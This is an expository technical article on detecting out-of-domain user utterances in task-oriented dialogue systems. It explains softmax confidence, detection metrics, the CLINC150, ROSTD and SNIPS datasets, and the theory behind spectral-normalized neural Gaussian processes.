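# Distance-aware uncertainty in deterministic networks for detecting out-of-domain inputs to dialogue systems

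## What is an out-of-domain input, and how is its detection measured?

Out-of-domain detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model in use receives an input that belongs to none of the categories it learned. It matters for task-oriented dialogue systems, which are chatbots and voice assistants that carry out requests such as checking a bank balance or setting an alarm. Developers train such a system on a fixed list of *intents*, the kinds of request it can handle. Users rarely know the list, and an *utterance*, one thing a user says or types, can be about anything. An utterance is *in-domain* if it expresses a supported intent and *out-of-domain* (OOD) otherwise. Some datasets use the term "out-of-scope" instead.

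One way to detect out-of-domain utterances is to give the system an uncertainty score that rises with an input's distance from the training data. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to obtain this score from a *deterministic network*, a neural network with one fixed set of weights that gives its answer in a single pass. Older methods are slower because they average the outputs of several networks, or of several passes through one network.

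### From utterance to action

*Snips Voice Platform* (Coucke, Saade et al., 2018) describes a typical voice assistant. Speech recognition turns sound into text. A language understanding component then classifies the intent and extracts the *slots*, which are the details an action needs. In a request to switch on the kitchen lights, the intent is SwitchLightOn and the room slot is "kitchen". A dialogue manager uses the intent and slots to perform the action or compose a reply. A text chatbot works the same way without speech recognition.

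The intent classifier has two parts. An *encoder*, often a transformer network such as BERT, turns the utterance into a *representation*, a vector of several hundred numbers. The last layer uses that vector to compute one score, called a *logit*, for each intent, and the system acts on the intent with the highest logit.

This arrangement cannot produce the answer "none of these". *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a weather chatbot that has to decide in real time whether to call one of its weather services or abstain. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) shows a personal finance assistant that answers a balance request correctly, then mistakes an unsupported request for a supported one and gives an irrelevant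 reply. Such a reply is a nuisance, but the mistake can do more harm when the intent triggers an action. For example, if a customer asks a bank's assistant to close a savings account and the nearest supported intent is "transfer money", the assistant may start a transfer.

### Softmax confidence

The usual measure of a classifier's certainty comes from the softmax function, which converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ intents into probabilities that sum to one:

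$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

For example, a banking assistant might have three intents, "transfer money", "check balance" and "report lost card", and assign an utterance logits of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The highest probability, 0.936, is the *softmax confidence*.

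Now suppose that another utterance has logits −6, −9 and −10. Every intent scores far worse than before, but the differences between the logits are the same, so the classifier again assigns a probability of 0.936 to "transfer money". Softmax confidence measures how much better the top intent fits than the others, so it can be high even when every intent fits poorly.

An unfamiliar input can even raise the classifier's confidence. In an ordinary last layer, each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, so doubling the representation's length without changing its direction doubles the logits, ignoring constant terms. Doubling logits of 4, 1 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.936 to 0.997. Liu and colleagues explain that such a classifier's confidence depends on the representation's distance from the decision boundaries, the surfaces on which two intents tie, rather than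 its distance from the training examples.

Softmax confidence is nonetheless the standard baseline for detection. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, define the score as $d(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$ and reject an utterance $x$ when $d(x)$ reaches a threshold $\theta$. The same rule works with any other uncertainty score. A common refinement divides all logits by a constant, the *temperature*, before the softmax. At temperature 2, the example's confidence of 0.936 falls to 0.736. This reduces extreme confidence and can change which of two utterances looks more uncertain, but the result still depends only on differences between logits.

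One way to detect out-of-domain inputs is to add an extra intent for "none of the above" and train it on out-of-domain examples. Larson and colleagues tried this in 2019 with BERT, on a dataset of 150 intents. With 100 out-of-domain training examples, the classifier labeled 96.9% of in-domain utterances correctly but caught only 40.3% of the out-of-domain ones. With 250 examples, it caught 59.2%. A threshold on softmax confidence, with no extra intent, caught 52.3%. No system they tested caught more than 66%.

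More examples help, but collecting them has practical limits. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, point out that out-of-domain language is an open class that includes slang, rhetorical questions and mixed languages, so no limited sample can cover it. The in-domain data also grow as a system gains users and intents, and the out-of-domain collection would have to grow with them. Most work on detection therefore uses only in-domain utterances for training.

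### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

A classifier can be uncertain because an input is ambiguous or because it lacks relevant training data. Ambiguity causes *aleatoric* uncertainty. For example, "Sort out my card payment" might mean paying a credit card bill or disputing a charge. If the assistant supports both intents, a good classifier should divide its probability between them, however many examples it has seen. Missing knowledge causes *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data can in principle reduce. For example, if the training data contain nothing about football, the classifier has no basis for choosing an intent for "Who won the match last night".

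Out-of-domain detection requires a measure of epistemic uncertainty. An assistant that treats all uncertainty alike will reject requests it could have resolved by asking one question, such as "Do you want to pay the bill or dispute a charge?"

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the line between the two a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and the features it receives. For example, "Cancel it" is ambiguous to a classifier that sees one utterance at a time, but may be clear to one that also receives the previous turn.

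### Ensembles, dropout and the cost of many passes

A *deep ensemble* estimates epistemic uncertainty by training several networks separately, from different random starting points, and averaging their predictions. Their predictions tend to agree where the data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere.

Suppose two networks each assign a probability of 0.5 to each of two intents. The networks agree, so the utterance is probably ambiguous. If instead one network assigns 0.9 and 0.1 and the other assigns 0.1 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5 and 0.5, but the networks disagree. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, can distinguish the two cases. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.693 in both (using natural logarithms), while the individual predictions each have an entropy of 0.693 in the first case and 0.325 in the second. Subtracting the individual entropy from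 the entropy of the average gives 0 in the first case and 0.368 in the second. This difference measures the disagreement between the networks and serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

*Monte Carlo dropout* produces varied predictions from one network. Dropout switches off random units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this when the system is in use. The system runs the same utterance through the network repeatedly, with different units off each time, and averages the results. This uses less memory than an ensemble, which has to store extra weights, but it doesn't save time.

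Liu and colleagues found that BERT took 10.42 milliseconds per sentence with an ordinary single pass, 84.46 with an ensemble of ten networks, and 85.62 with ten passes of Monte Carlo dropout. A large server may be able to handle this eightfold increase, though every utterance requires the extra computation. Small devices have less computing power to spare. The language understanding software of Coucke and colleagues, which is far lighter than BERT, needed about 60 milliseconds per query on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. Ten passes at that speed would take about 0.6 seconds.

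Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) note in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that if all members of an ensemble are confident far from the training data, their average is confident there too. Gillis and Trappenberg still treat deep ensembles as the gold standard for overall uncertainty quality. But they also place several distance-based single-pass methods in the top tier for out-of-domain detection, and these methods need only a fraction of the computation. Deterministic networks are attractive because they can combine strong detection with low computation.

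### Measures of detection

A detector gives each utterance an uncertainty score, and researchers check how well the scores separate out-of-domain utterances from in-domain ones. The invented scores below are for a banking assistant with twenty intents, none of which covers closing an account.

| Uncertainty | Utterance | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | who won the match last night | out-of-domain |
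| 0.70 | play some jazz | out-of-domain |
| 0.60 | the machine swallowed my plastic | in-domain |
| 0.40 | close my savings account | out-of-domain |
| 0.30 | shift fifty to my other account | in-domain |
| 0.20 | how much have I got left | in-domain |
| 0.10 | my card is missing | in-domain |
| 0.05 | what is my balance | in-domain |

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random out-of-domain utterance scores higher than a random in-domain one. Three out-of-domain and five in-domain utterances make 15 pairs. The out-of-domain utterance scores higher in all but one pair, where the in-domain utterance about a swallowed card scores higher than the out-of-domain one about a savings account, so AUROC is 14/15, or 0.933. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

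**AUPR** is the area under the precision-recall curve, with out-of-domain as the class to detect. Precision is the share of flagged utterances that are out-of-domain, and recall is the share of out-of-domain utterances that are flagged. If we flag utterances in order from the top of the table, precision is 1/1 at the first out-of-domain utterance, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The mean of these values, 0.917, is a standard estimate of the area.

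The two measures react differently to the mix of utterances. Suppose that each in-domain row stood for ten utterances with the same score, so that 50 in-domain utterances faced 3 out-of-domain ones. AUROC would stay at 0.933. But the detector would now raise ten false alarms before it reached the savings account, precision there would fall to 3/13, and AUPR would drop to 0.744. Random scores give an AUPR roughly equal to the out-of-domain share of the test set, so AUPR figures from test sets with different shares are not comparable. (Gangal and colleagues call AUPR insensitive to class imbalance, which this example contradicts.)

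**The false positive rate at 95% detection**, or FPR@95, is the share of in-domain utterances that the detector wrongly rejects when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of out-of-domain utterances. In the example, there are only three out-of-domain utterances, so catching 95% requires catching all three, which puts the threshold at 0.40. One of the five in-domain utterances scores above 0.40, so FPR@95 is 20%.

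Some papers reverse this measure. They set the threshold to accept 95% of in-domain utterances and report the share of out-of-domain ones that are wrongly accepted, which is one in three in the table. Podolskiy and colleagues report both versions, and a reader comparing papers has to check which one each uses. Larson and colleagues consider accepting an out-of-domain request worse than rejecting an in-domain one, because the user gets a completely wrong response, while a needless rejection only leads to a fallback reply and another try.

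**Expected calibration error**, or ECE, asks whether stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers. It sorts $n$ predictions by confidence into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights the gaps by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

To calculate ECE for the table, we define confidence as one minus uncertainty and assume the classifier names the right intent for all five in-domain utterances. We count every out-of-domain utterance as an error because no intent is right for it. We then split the predictions into two bins at a confidence of 0.5. The lower bin has three predictions, with average confidence 0.267 and accuracy 0.333. The upper bin has five, with average confidence 0.79 and accuracy 0.80. ECE is 3/8 × 0.067 + 5/8 × 0.01, or about 0.03,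 which looks excellent.

On only the five in-domain utterances, the same confidences give an ECE of 0.25, because the classifier labels all five correctly but with much too little confidence. ECE can therefore depend heavily on the choice of test data. Liu and colleagues used 15 bins and computed ECE for their dialogue experiment over in-domain and out-of-domain utterances together, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from in-domain tests.

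A low ECE does not show that a detector is useful. If 20% of utterances are balance requests, a classifier that labels every utterance "check balance" with 20% confidence has an ECE of zero. But it gives every utterance the same uncertainty, so it cannot distinguish out-of-domain inputs from in-domain ones.

### The test datasets

Three English datasets recur in this research. They differ most in where their out-of-domain utterances come from.

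| | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intents | 150 | 12, or 3 broad ones | 7 |
| In-domain training | 15,000 | 30,521 | 13,084 |
| In-domain validation | 3,000 | 4,181 | 700 |
| In-domain test | 4,500 | 8,621 | 700, before any intents are held out |
| Out-of-domain | 1,200 | 4,590 | none; researchers hold out intents |

**CLINC150** is a dataset by Larson and colleagues. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) describes its intents as covering ten domains, such as banking, travel and kitchen, with 15 intents in each. Crowd workers wrote the queries by rephrasing examples or responding to scenarios. Some of the out-of-domain queries are workers' mistakes, written for one of the intents but matching none. The others are answers to prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. The out-of-domain queries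 resemble the in-domain ones in style and often in subject. For instance, the system can send a text message, but "create a contact labeled mom" is out-of-domain. Only about 69% of the queries written for the out-of-domain prompts were out-of-domain, and a few wrong labels remain in the data.

Published descriptions of CLINC150 differ on its size. In their 2020 and 2022 papers, Liu and colleagues report 150 training sentences for each of the 150 classes and 1,500 out-of-domain utterances. Podolskiy and colleagues report 15,000 training utterances (100 per intent) and 1,000 out-of-domain test utterances.

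The second account is right. Larson and colleagues give each intent 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test queries, and they divide the 1,200 out-of-domain queries into 100 for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's record, *CLINC150* (2020), and TensorFlow's dataset catalogue list the same numbers. The figure of 150 sentences is probably the total per intent, since 100, 20 and 30 make 150. The figure of 1,500 matches no released version. One variant has 150 more out-of-domain training queries, for a total of 1,350 out-of-domain queries.

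The full test set therefore has 5,500 utterances, 18% of them out-of-domain, and a detector with random scores would get an AUPR of about 0.18. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) still uses this split of 4,500 in-domain and 1,000 out-of-domain utterances to test methods for sorting texts into categories.

Gangal and colleagues built **ROSTD** (Real Out-of-Domain Sentences From Task-oriented Dialog) by having annotators write sentences that fell outside an existing collection of requests about topics such as alarms and the weather. The annotators saw examples of every intent and had to write grammatical, sensible English, so that a detector could not succeed by spotting gibberish. Two other people checked each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. About a third of the sentences are underspecified queries, and 28% are subjective questions, such as what colour goes well with navy blue. Another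 fifth ask for actions well beyond the assistant's abilities, like making a pot of coffee. A high score on ROSTD is weaker evidence than the same score on CLINC150, because many of its sentences are very different from requests about alarms and weather, and it has few classes to confuse.

**SNIPS**, from Coucke and colleagues, contains over 16,000 queries for seven intents, including GetWeather, PlayMusic and BookRestaurant. It has no out-of-domain data, so researchers remove a few intents from training and treat their utterances as out-of-domain in the test. They usually keep intents that cover about 75% of the training data. Larson and colleagues object that these out-of-domain utterances come from a small set of coherent classes that differ substantially from the rest, whereas those of real users vary widely.

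The choice of held-out intents also affects the score. Podolskiy and colleagues found that scores drop sharply when only one of two easily confused intents, such as searching for film screenings and searching for creative works, is held out. Researchers therefore average over several random splits, but with 700 test utterances the scores still vary widely. A baseline can also look nearly adequate on one dataset and poor on another. In the 2019 experiments of Gangal and colleagues, softmax confidence from a small recurrent network had an AUROC of 0.935 ± 0.045 on SNIPS but only 0.708 on ROSTD.

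## Why should uncertainty grow with distance from the training data?

The main theoretical case for distance-based uncertainty comes from Liu and colleagues (2020, extended in 2022). They ask which predictions would do the least damage in the worst case if a classifier has learned nothing about out-of-domain inputs. Those predictions depend on the probability that an input is in-domain, which they propose judging by the input's distance from the training data.

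### The worst-case argument

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all possible inputs, which for a dialogue system means everything a user might say. Liu and colleagues split it into an in-domain part, $\mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}$, and an out-of-domain part that contains the rest. The true probability $p^*(y \mid x)$ of label $y$ for input $x$ then has two components:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x, x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})\, p^*(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}) + p^*(y \mid x, x \notin \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})\, p^*(x \notin \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})$$

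The training data come only from the in-domain part of the input space. A classifier can learn from them how labels depend on in-domain inputs, but more in-domain data won't teach it what happens elsewhere.

Comparing possible predictions requires a loss function. Liu and colleagues use a *strictly proper scoring rule*, a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Examples are the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the correct label and 0 for the others), and the log loss, the usual loss for training classifiers. Expected calibration error is unsuitable because a useless classifier can get a perfect score of zero.

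Let $S(p, p^*)$ be the expected score of predictions $p$ over all inputs. Nobody can minimise it directly, because the out-of-domain part of $p^*$ is unknown. Liu and colleagues therefore minimise the worst value it could take:

$$\inf_{p} \; \sup_{p^*} \; S(p, p^*)$$

The supremum covers every $p^*$ that agrees with the training data in-domain, with no restriction elsewhere. This *minimax* problem is like a game in which an adversary looks at the predictions and then chooses the out-of-domain labels. Its solution for $K$ labels is

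$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})\, p^*(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}) + \frac{1}{K}\, p^*(x \notin \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})$$

The best strategy is to use the classifier's prediction for in-domain inputs and give every label the same probability for out-of-domain inputs. The banking assistant with three intents gave "transfer money" a probability of 0.936. If the utterance has a 0.9 probability of being in-domain, the formula lowers this to 0.876. If the in-domain probability is 0.1, the result is 0.394, close to the 0.333 of an even three-way split.

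The proof separates the expected score into an in-domain and an out-of-domain term. Training has already settled the in-domain term. In the other term, the adversary can choose a label for each input independently, so it is enough to find the best prediction for one input. With the Brier score, this takes only a few steps. If label $j$ is correct, the score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=j])^2 = 1 - 2p_j + \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2$$

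The adversary picks the label with the lowest probability, which is at most $1/K$. The sum of the squared probabilities is at least $1/K$. The worst-case score is therefore at least $1 - 1/K$, and only the uniform prediction achieves this minimum.

With three intents, the uniform prediction scores 0.667 whichever intent is correct. The assistant's confident prediction of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 scores 0.007 if the first intent is correct, but 1.845 if the third is.

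Liu and colleagues prove the result for the Bregman scores, a wider family that includes the log loss. They rely on a 2004 theorem by Grünwald and Dawid, which implies that the best worst-case prediction is the one with the highest entropy. When the only constraint is that the probabilities sum to one, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy.

### What the argument assumes

Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that uniform prediction is a cautious strategy. It is optimal if the out-of-domain labels are adversarial and all classes differ in meaning. They give the example of a cancer model applied to unfamiliar patients who turn out to have a type of cancer that needs a completely different treatment. But an image classifier that has learned the class "truck" has good reason to favour it when given a picture of a pickup truck. Similarly, a banking assistant that cannot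 close accounts might still write a better fallback reply by recognising that a request concerns accounts.

The argument also assumes that every out-of-domain input has a correct label among the $K$ classes, but a question like "Who won the match last night" has none in a banking assistant. A uniform prediction is therefore useful to a dialogue system mainly as a signal to abstain.

Another limitation is that the proof treats the two domains as non-overlapping, so every utterance has an in-domain probability of either 0 or 1. When the probability is in between, the formula is a sensible compromise, but it does not always give the best worst-case prediction.

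For example, suppose there are two intents, the classifier gives the first a probability of 1, and the utterance has an even chance of being in-domain. The formula then gives the intents probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If the second intent is correct whenever the utterance is out-of-domain, the expected Brier score is 0.625, which is worse than the 0.5 that a uniform prediction guarantees.

Liu and colleagues use the formula, which they do not present as a practical algorithm, to show that good uncertainty estimates require the probability that an input is in-domain. They argue that if this probability were irrelevant, it would not appear in the optimal solution. An ordinary softmax classifier does not estimate this probability.

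### From domain probability to distance

Liu and colleagues also call distance awareness a necessary condition for good uncertainty estimates. This claim goes beyond the proof, which does not specify how to estimate the domain probability. A developer with enough out-of-domain utterances could estimate it by training a separate classifier on them instead of using distance.

Using distance to detect out-of-domain utterances assumes that they resemble the training examples less than in-domain utterances do. This can be wrong for in-domain requests with unusual wording, such as "The machine swallowed my plastic" for a problem with a card, and for out-of-domain requests that sound like ordinary banking requests, such as "close my savings account" when the assistant has no intent for closing accounts.

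*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives a separate reason to use distance. An input's distance to the training data falls when new examples are added near it, and so does epistemic uncertainty. The paper therefore treats distance in the representation space as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, provided that the representation meets certain conditions.

In 2020, Liu and colleagues defined a model as *distance aware* if some summary $u(x)$ of its predictions, such as their entropy or variance, satisfies

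$$u(x) = v\bigl(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})\bigr), \qquad d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}} \, \lVert x - x' \rVert^2$$

Here $v$ is a monotonic function, and $d$ is the average squared distance between $x$ and the in-domain data.

When the data form separate clusters, averaging squared distances can make the empty space between them count as closer to the training data than the training examples themselves. Suppose half of the training examples lie at −10 on a line and half at +10. The midpoint is 10 away from every example, so its mean squared distance is 100. A training example at +10 is 0 away from half the data and 20 away from the other half, so its mean squared distance is 200.

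The mean squared distance from an input to the training data equals the input's squared distance from the mean of the data, plus the data's variance. The definition therefore measures distance from the mean, even if no examples are near the mean. In 2022, Liu and colleagues replaced the squared distance with plain distance. With this change, every point from −10 to +10 in the example has an average distance of 10.

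Distance to the nearest example would be 10 at the midpoint and 0 at the training points, which is closer to what a detector needs. The difference matters for dialogue systems because their training data usually form a cluster for each intent, and an out-of-domain utterance can fall between clusters.

### Gaussian processes and softmax layers

The standard example of a distance-aware model is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. A *kernel* sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on the distance between them:

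$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x' \rVert^2\right)$$

Before training, the function's value at every input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A training example reduces the variance at its own location and at nearby, strongly correlated inputs. The remaining variance at a new input is

$$u(x) = 1 - \mathbf{k}^\top \mathbf{V}\, \mathbf{k}$$

where $\mathbf{k}$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each training input, and $\mathbf{V}$ is a matrix that depends only on the training data. As $x$ moves away from all the examples, the kernel values approach 0 and the variance returns to 1. The mean returns to 0 as well. In a classifier with one such function per intent, all logits then become equal, which gives the uniform prediction of the minimax solution.

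An ordinary last layer behaves very differently. Suppose a representation is a single number $x$, and the training data has one example of "check balance" at −1 and one of "transfer money" at +1. A softmax layer with logits $-2x$ and $2x$ classifies both correctly. The table compares the layer's uncertainty, defined as one minus softmax confidence, with the variance of a Gaussian process fitted to the same two examples with no observation noise.

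| Position $x$ | Distance to nearest example | Softmax uncertainty | Gaussian process variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.352 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.627 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.000006 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 9 | almost 0 | 1.000 |

Softmax uncertainty keeps falling as $x$ moves away from the decision boundary at $x = 0$, even far from both examples. The variance of the Gaussian process is lowest at the examples and is close to its maximum at $x = 10$.

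The Gaussian process is also uncertain in gaps between training examples. With examples at −10 and +10, its variance is almost 1 at the midpoint and 0 at the examples. This contradicts the literal definition of distance awareness, under which the midpoint is closer to the data than either example is, but it matches the definition's evident intention. When Liu and colleagues fitted an exact Gaussian process to one-dimensional data in two clumps, the variance was likewise low near the training points and high elsewhere.

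Liu and colleagues still recommend distance from the decision boundary for finding ambiguous inputs when all inputs are in-domain. For example, an utterance halfway between "pay a bill" and "dispute a charge" may be close to many training examples, so its distance from the data would not reveal the ambiguity. Liu and colleagues prefer distance from the data when inputs may differ from those in training and a mistake could have serious consequences. A dialogue system faces both situations, and their proposed method combines the two distances in one prediction.

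### Two conditions for a deep network

A Gaussian process that takes raw images or text as input usually generalises poorly, because distances between high-dimensional inputs correspond poorly to differences in content. A common solution is to compute a representation with a neural network encoder $h$ and pass it to a last layer $g$, so that the model is $g(h(x))$. Liu and colleagues require the last layer to be distance aware with respect to the representations, which a Gaussian process can achieve. They also require the encoder to preserve distances, so that inputs far from the training data have representations far from those of the training data.

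The *bi-Lipschitz condition* makes the requirement on the encoder precise. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$L_1 \, d_X(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \, d_X(x_1, x_2)$$

where $d_X$ is a suitable distance between inputs, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants with $L_1 < L_2$. If $L_1$ is 0.5 and $L_2$ is 2, two inputs that are 10 apart must have representations between 5 and 20 apart. The upper limit makes the encoder *smooth*, so that a trivial change to the input cannot move the representation far. The lower limit makes it *sensitive*, so that very different inputs cannot end up in the same place.

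Liu and colleagues demonstrated both conditions on artificial datasets of points in a plane. In "two ovals", the classes are flattened clouds that a straight line can separate, and in "two moons" they are crescents that require a curved boundary. They drew 500 training points from each class and placed a third cloud of points elsewhere in the plane as out-of-domain data. They compared an ordinary Gaussian process, which took the coordinates directly as input, with several methods based on a 12-layer network.

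All the models separated the two classes almost perfectly, but their uncertainty differed. The Gaussian process was uncertain everywhere except near the training data. An ensemble of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes were uncertain mainly near the decision boundary, and they gave the out-of-domain cloud low uncertainty. When a network had a Gaussian process as its last layer but no constraint on its encoder, its uncertainty still followed the decision boundary closely. Only the network that also had spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances, came close to matching the ordinary Gaussian process's uncertainty.

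In the main figure of their 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues compared the models unevenly, plotting variance for the Gaussian process models but a measure based on class probabilities for the ensemble and dropout. When they used class probabilities for every model, the decision boundary had more influence than in the variance plots. The 2022 paper uses class probabilities throughout and reaches the same conclusion about which network comes closest to the Gaussian process.

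van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, obtained similar results on two moons with a different kind of Gaussian process. Their softmax network was certain everywhere except on the boundary. A Gaussian process on an unconstrained network was certain even far from the data, and adding constraints to the network largely fixed this. These experiments show that the mechanism can work. They are weak evidence about language, because straight-line distance in a plane is meaningful by design.

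### Feature collapse

The unconstrained networks failed because of *feature collapse*, in which they mapped clearly different inputs to nearly the same representation. The last layer receives only the representation, so if an out-of-domain input has the same representation as a training example, even a perfect Gaussian process will assign it low uncertainty.

van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained to separate two clouds of points. They then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a single line, and one marked point, originally far from both clouds, landed on top of the training data. A network with residual connections and spectral normalization kept the relative distances largely intact.

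Collapse occurs because a classifier needs only the information that separates its classes. If "transfer money" is the only intent whose training examples mention savings accounts, the word "savings" is enough to identify it, and the encoder can ignore the verb. "Close my savings account" may then get almost the same representation as "move fifty to my savings account". In geometric terms, Liu and colleagues describe training as stretching the representation along the directions that separate the classes and leaving it insensitive to other directions.

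Training the encoder together with a Gaussian process can make the problem worse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that the training objective includes a complexity penalty, $\log \lvert \mathbf{K} + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I} \rvert$, where $\mathbf{K}$ contains the kernel values between training examples and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Once the model fits the data, training lowers the objective further by reducing this penalty.

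With two examples and a noise variance of 0.1, the determinant is 1.21 if their representations are far apart and 0.21 if they coincide. The encoder can therefore lower the penalty by moving the representations closer together.

A bi-Lipschitz constraint can greatly improve detection. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two existing Gaussian process methods on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and used pictures of house numbers as out-of-domain inputs. Without the constraint, the methods had AUROCs of 0.498, which is no better than chance, and 0.876. With it, they reached 0.959 and 0.958. Classification accuracy rose only from about 94% to 96%. However, the constrained models also used a different network architecture, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement.

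*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) supports this caution. In its experiments on image data, bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced feature collapse, but most of the benefit came from *residual connections*, which help information pass through a layer by adding the layer's input to its output. When the network was instead trained to reconstruct its input from the representation, some features that did not help classification still collapsed completely.

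Test accuracy doesn't show whether a network's representations have collapsed. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two small networks that classify the two moons dataset equally well, although one has collapsed representations. A developer who checks only in-domain accuracy would have no reason to prefer the network without collapse.

Researchers also disagree about how tightly to constrain the encoder. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that small Lipschitz constants can increase collapse. Lowering the upper limit on stretching forces a function's outputs closer to their mean. This is a valid objection to lowering the upper limit alone, but it is weaker against the full bi-Lipschitz condition, whose lower limit prevents distinct inputs from merging. If the encoder shrinks all distances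 equally, their order stays the same, and a kernel with a shorter length scale can compensate for the shrinkage.

*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates feature collapse to *neural collapse*, a pattern in trained classifiers in which inputs from the same class have similar or even identical representations. Some collapse is useful, because an intent classifier should give "what is my balance" and "how much have I got left" similar representations. It becomes harmful when an out-of-domain utterance gets nearly the same representation as these in-domain ones.

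Liu and colleagues aim to preserve distance only approximately, because they consider strict preservation impossible and probably undesirable. Encoders often produce representations with fewer dimensions than their inputs, which loses some information, and a very tight constraint leaves the network little freedom to learn.

### What distance means for sentences

The theory requires a distance $d_X$ that reflects meaningful differences between inputs. For language, Liu and colleagues suggest semantic similarity rather than the number of words or characters that differ. They also sketch a formal version, in which the distance between two inputs is a weighted sum of their differences in various attributes. A domain expert chooses the weights. For a banking assistant, the requested action would have a high weight and politeness almost none.

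A network receives words, not their meanings, so a general limit on how much it stretches distances applies to differences in wording, which may not match differences in meaning. Rephrasing a request can change most of its words but little of its meaning, while adding the single word "not" can reverse it.

Let $d_S$ be the surface distance between two sentences and $\rho = d_X / d_S$ the ratio of semantic to surface distance. If the encoder satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition for surface distance, then

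$$\frac{L_1}{\rho}\, d_X \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert \;\le\; \frac{L_2}{\rho}\, d_X$$

Liu and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue that limits on surface distance still provide a basic, though looser, guarantee for semantic distance. This guarantee can be too weak to rank sentences correctly.

For example, if the lower and upper limits are 0.5 and 2, and adding "not" to "transfer the money" creates a surface distance of 1 and a semantic distance of 10, the two representations can be at most 2 apart. A paraphrase with a surface distance of 10 and a semantic distance of 1 must be at least 5 away from the original, so the encoder has to place the paraphrase further away than the reversed request. Limits of 0.1 and 10 would allow the encoder to place them in the right order but would not require it.

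The bi-Lipschitz condition therefore protects against extreme distortion, but a network has to learn which differences matter in some other way. Liu and colleagues mention pretraining on large collections of text, and data augmentation, which creates altered copies of training examples. Augmentation can train a network to ignore changes that preserve meaning and respond to those that alter it, such as an added "not". It gives a stronger guarantee near the training examples than spectral normalization, but it requires someone to know in advance which changes affect meaning.

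## How does a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process estimate uncertainty?

A *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process* (SNGP) is an ordinary neural classifier with two changes, one for each condition in the previous section. Spectral normalization limits how much the encoder's layers can stretch distances, and an approximate Gaussian process replaces the last layer. Liu and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 and revised several details in 2022. Training still uses gradient descent, and a prediction takes only one pass through the encoder.

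### Spectral normalization

Many networks, including transformers, consist of residual blocks. Each block computes $x + g(x)$, the sum of its input and a learned function of that input. Suppose that $g$ multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most $\alpha$, which is less than 1. If two inputs are $d$ apart, the term $x$ keeps them $d$ apart, and the term $g(x)$ can move them closer together or further apart by at most $\alpha d$. For an encoder $h$ with $m$ such blocks in a row, this gives

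$$(1-\alpha)^m\, d \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^m\, d$$

This is a bi-Lipschitz condition. The lower limit depends on the residual connection, because $g$ alone could map every input to the same point.

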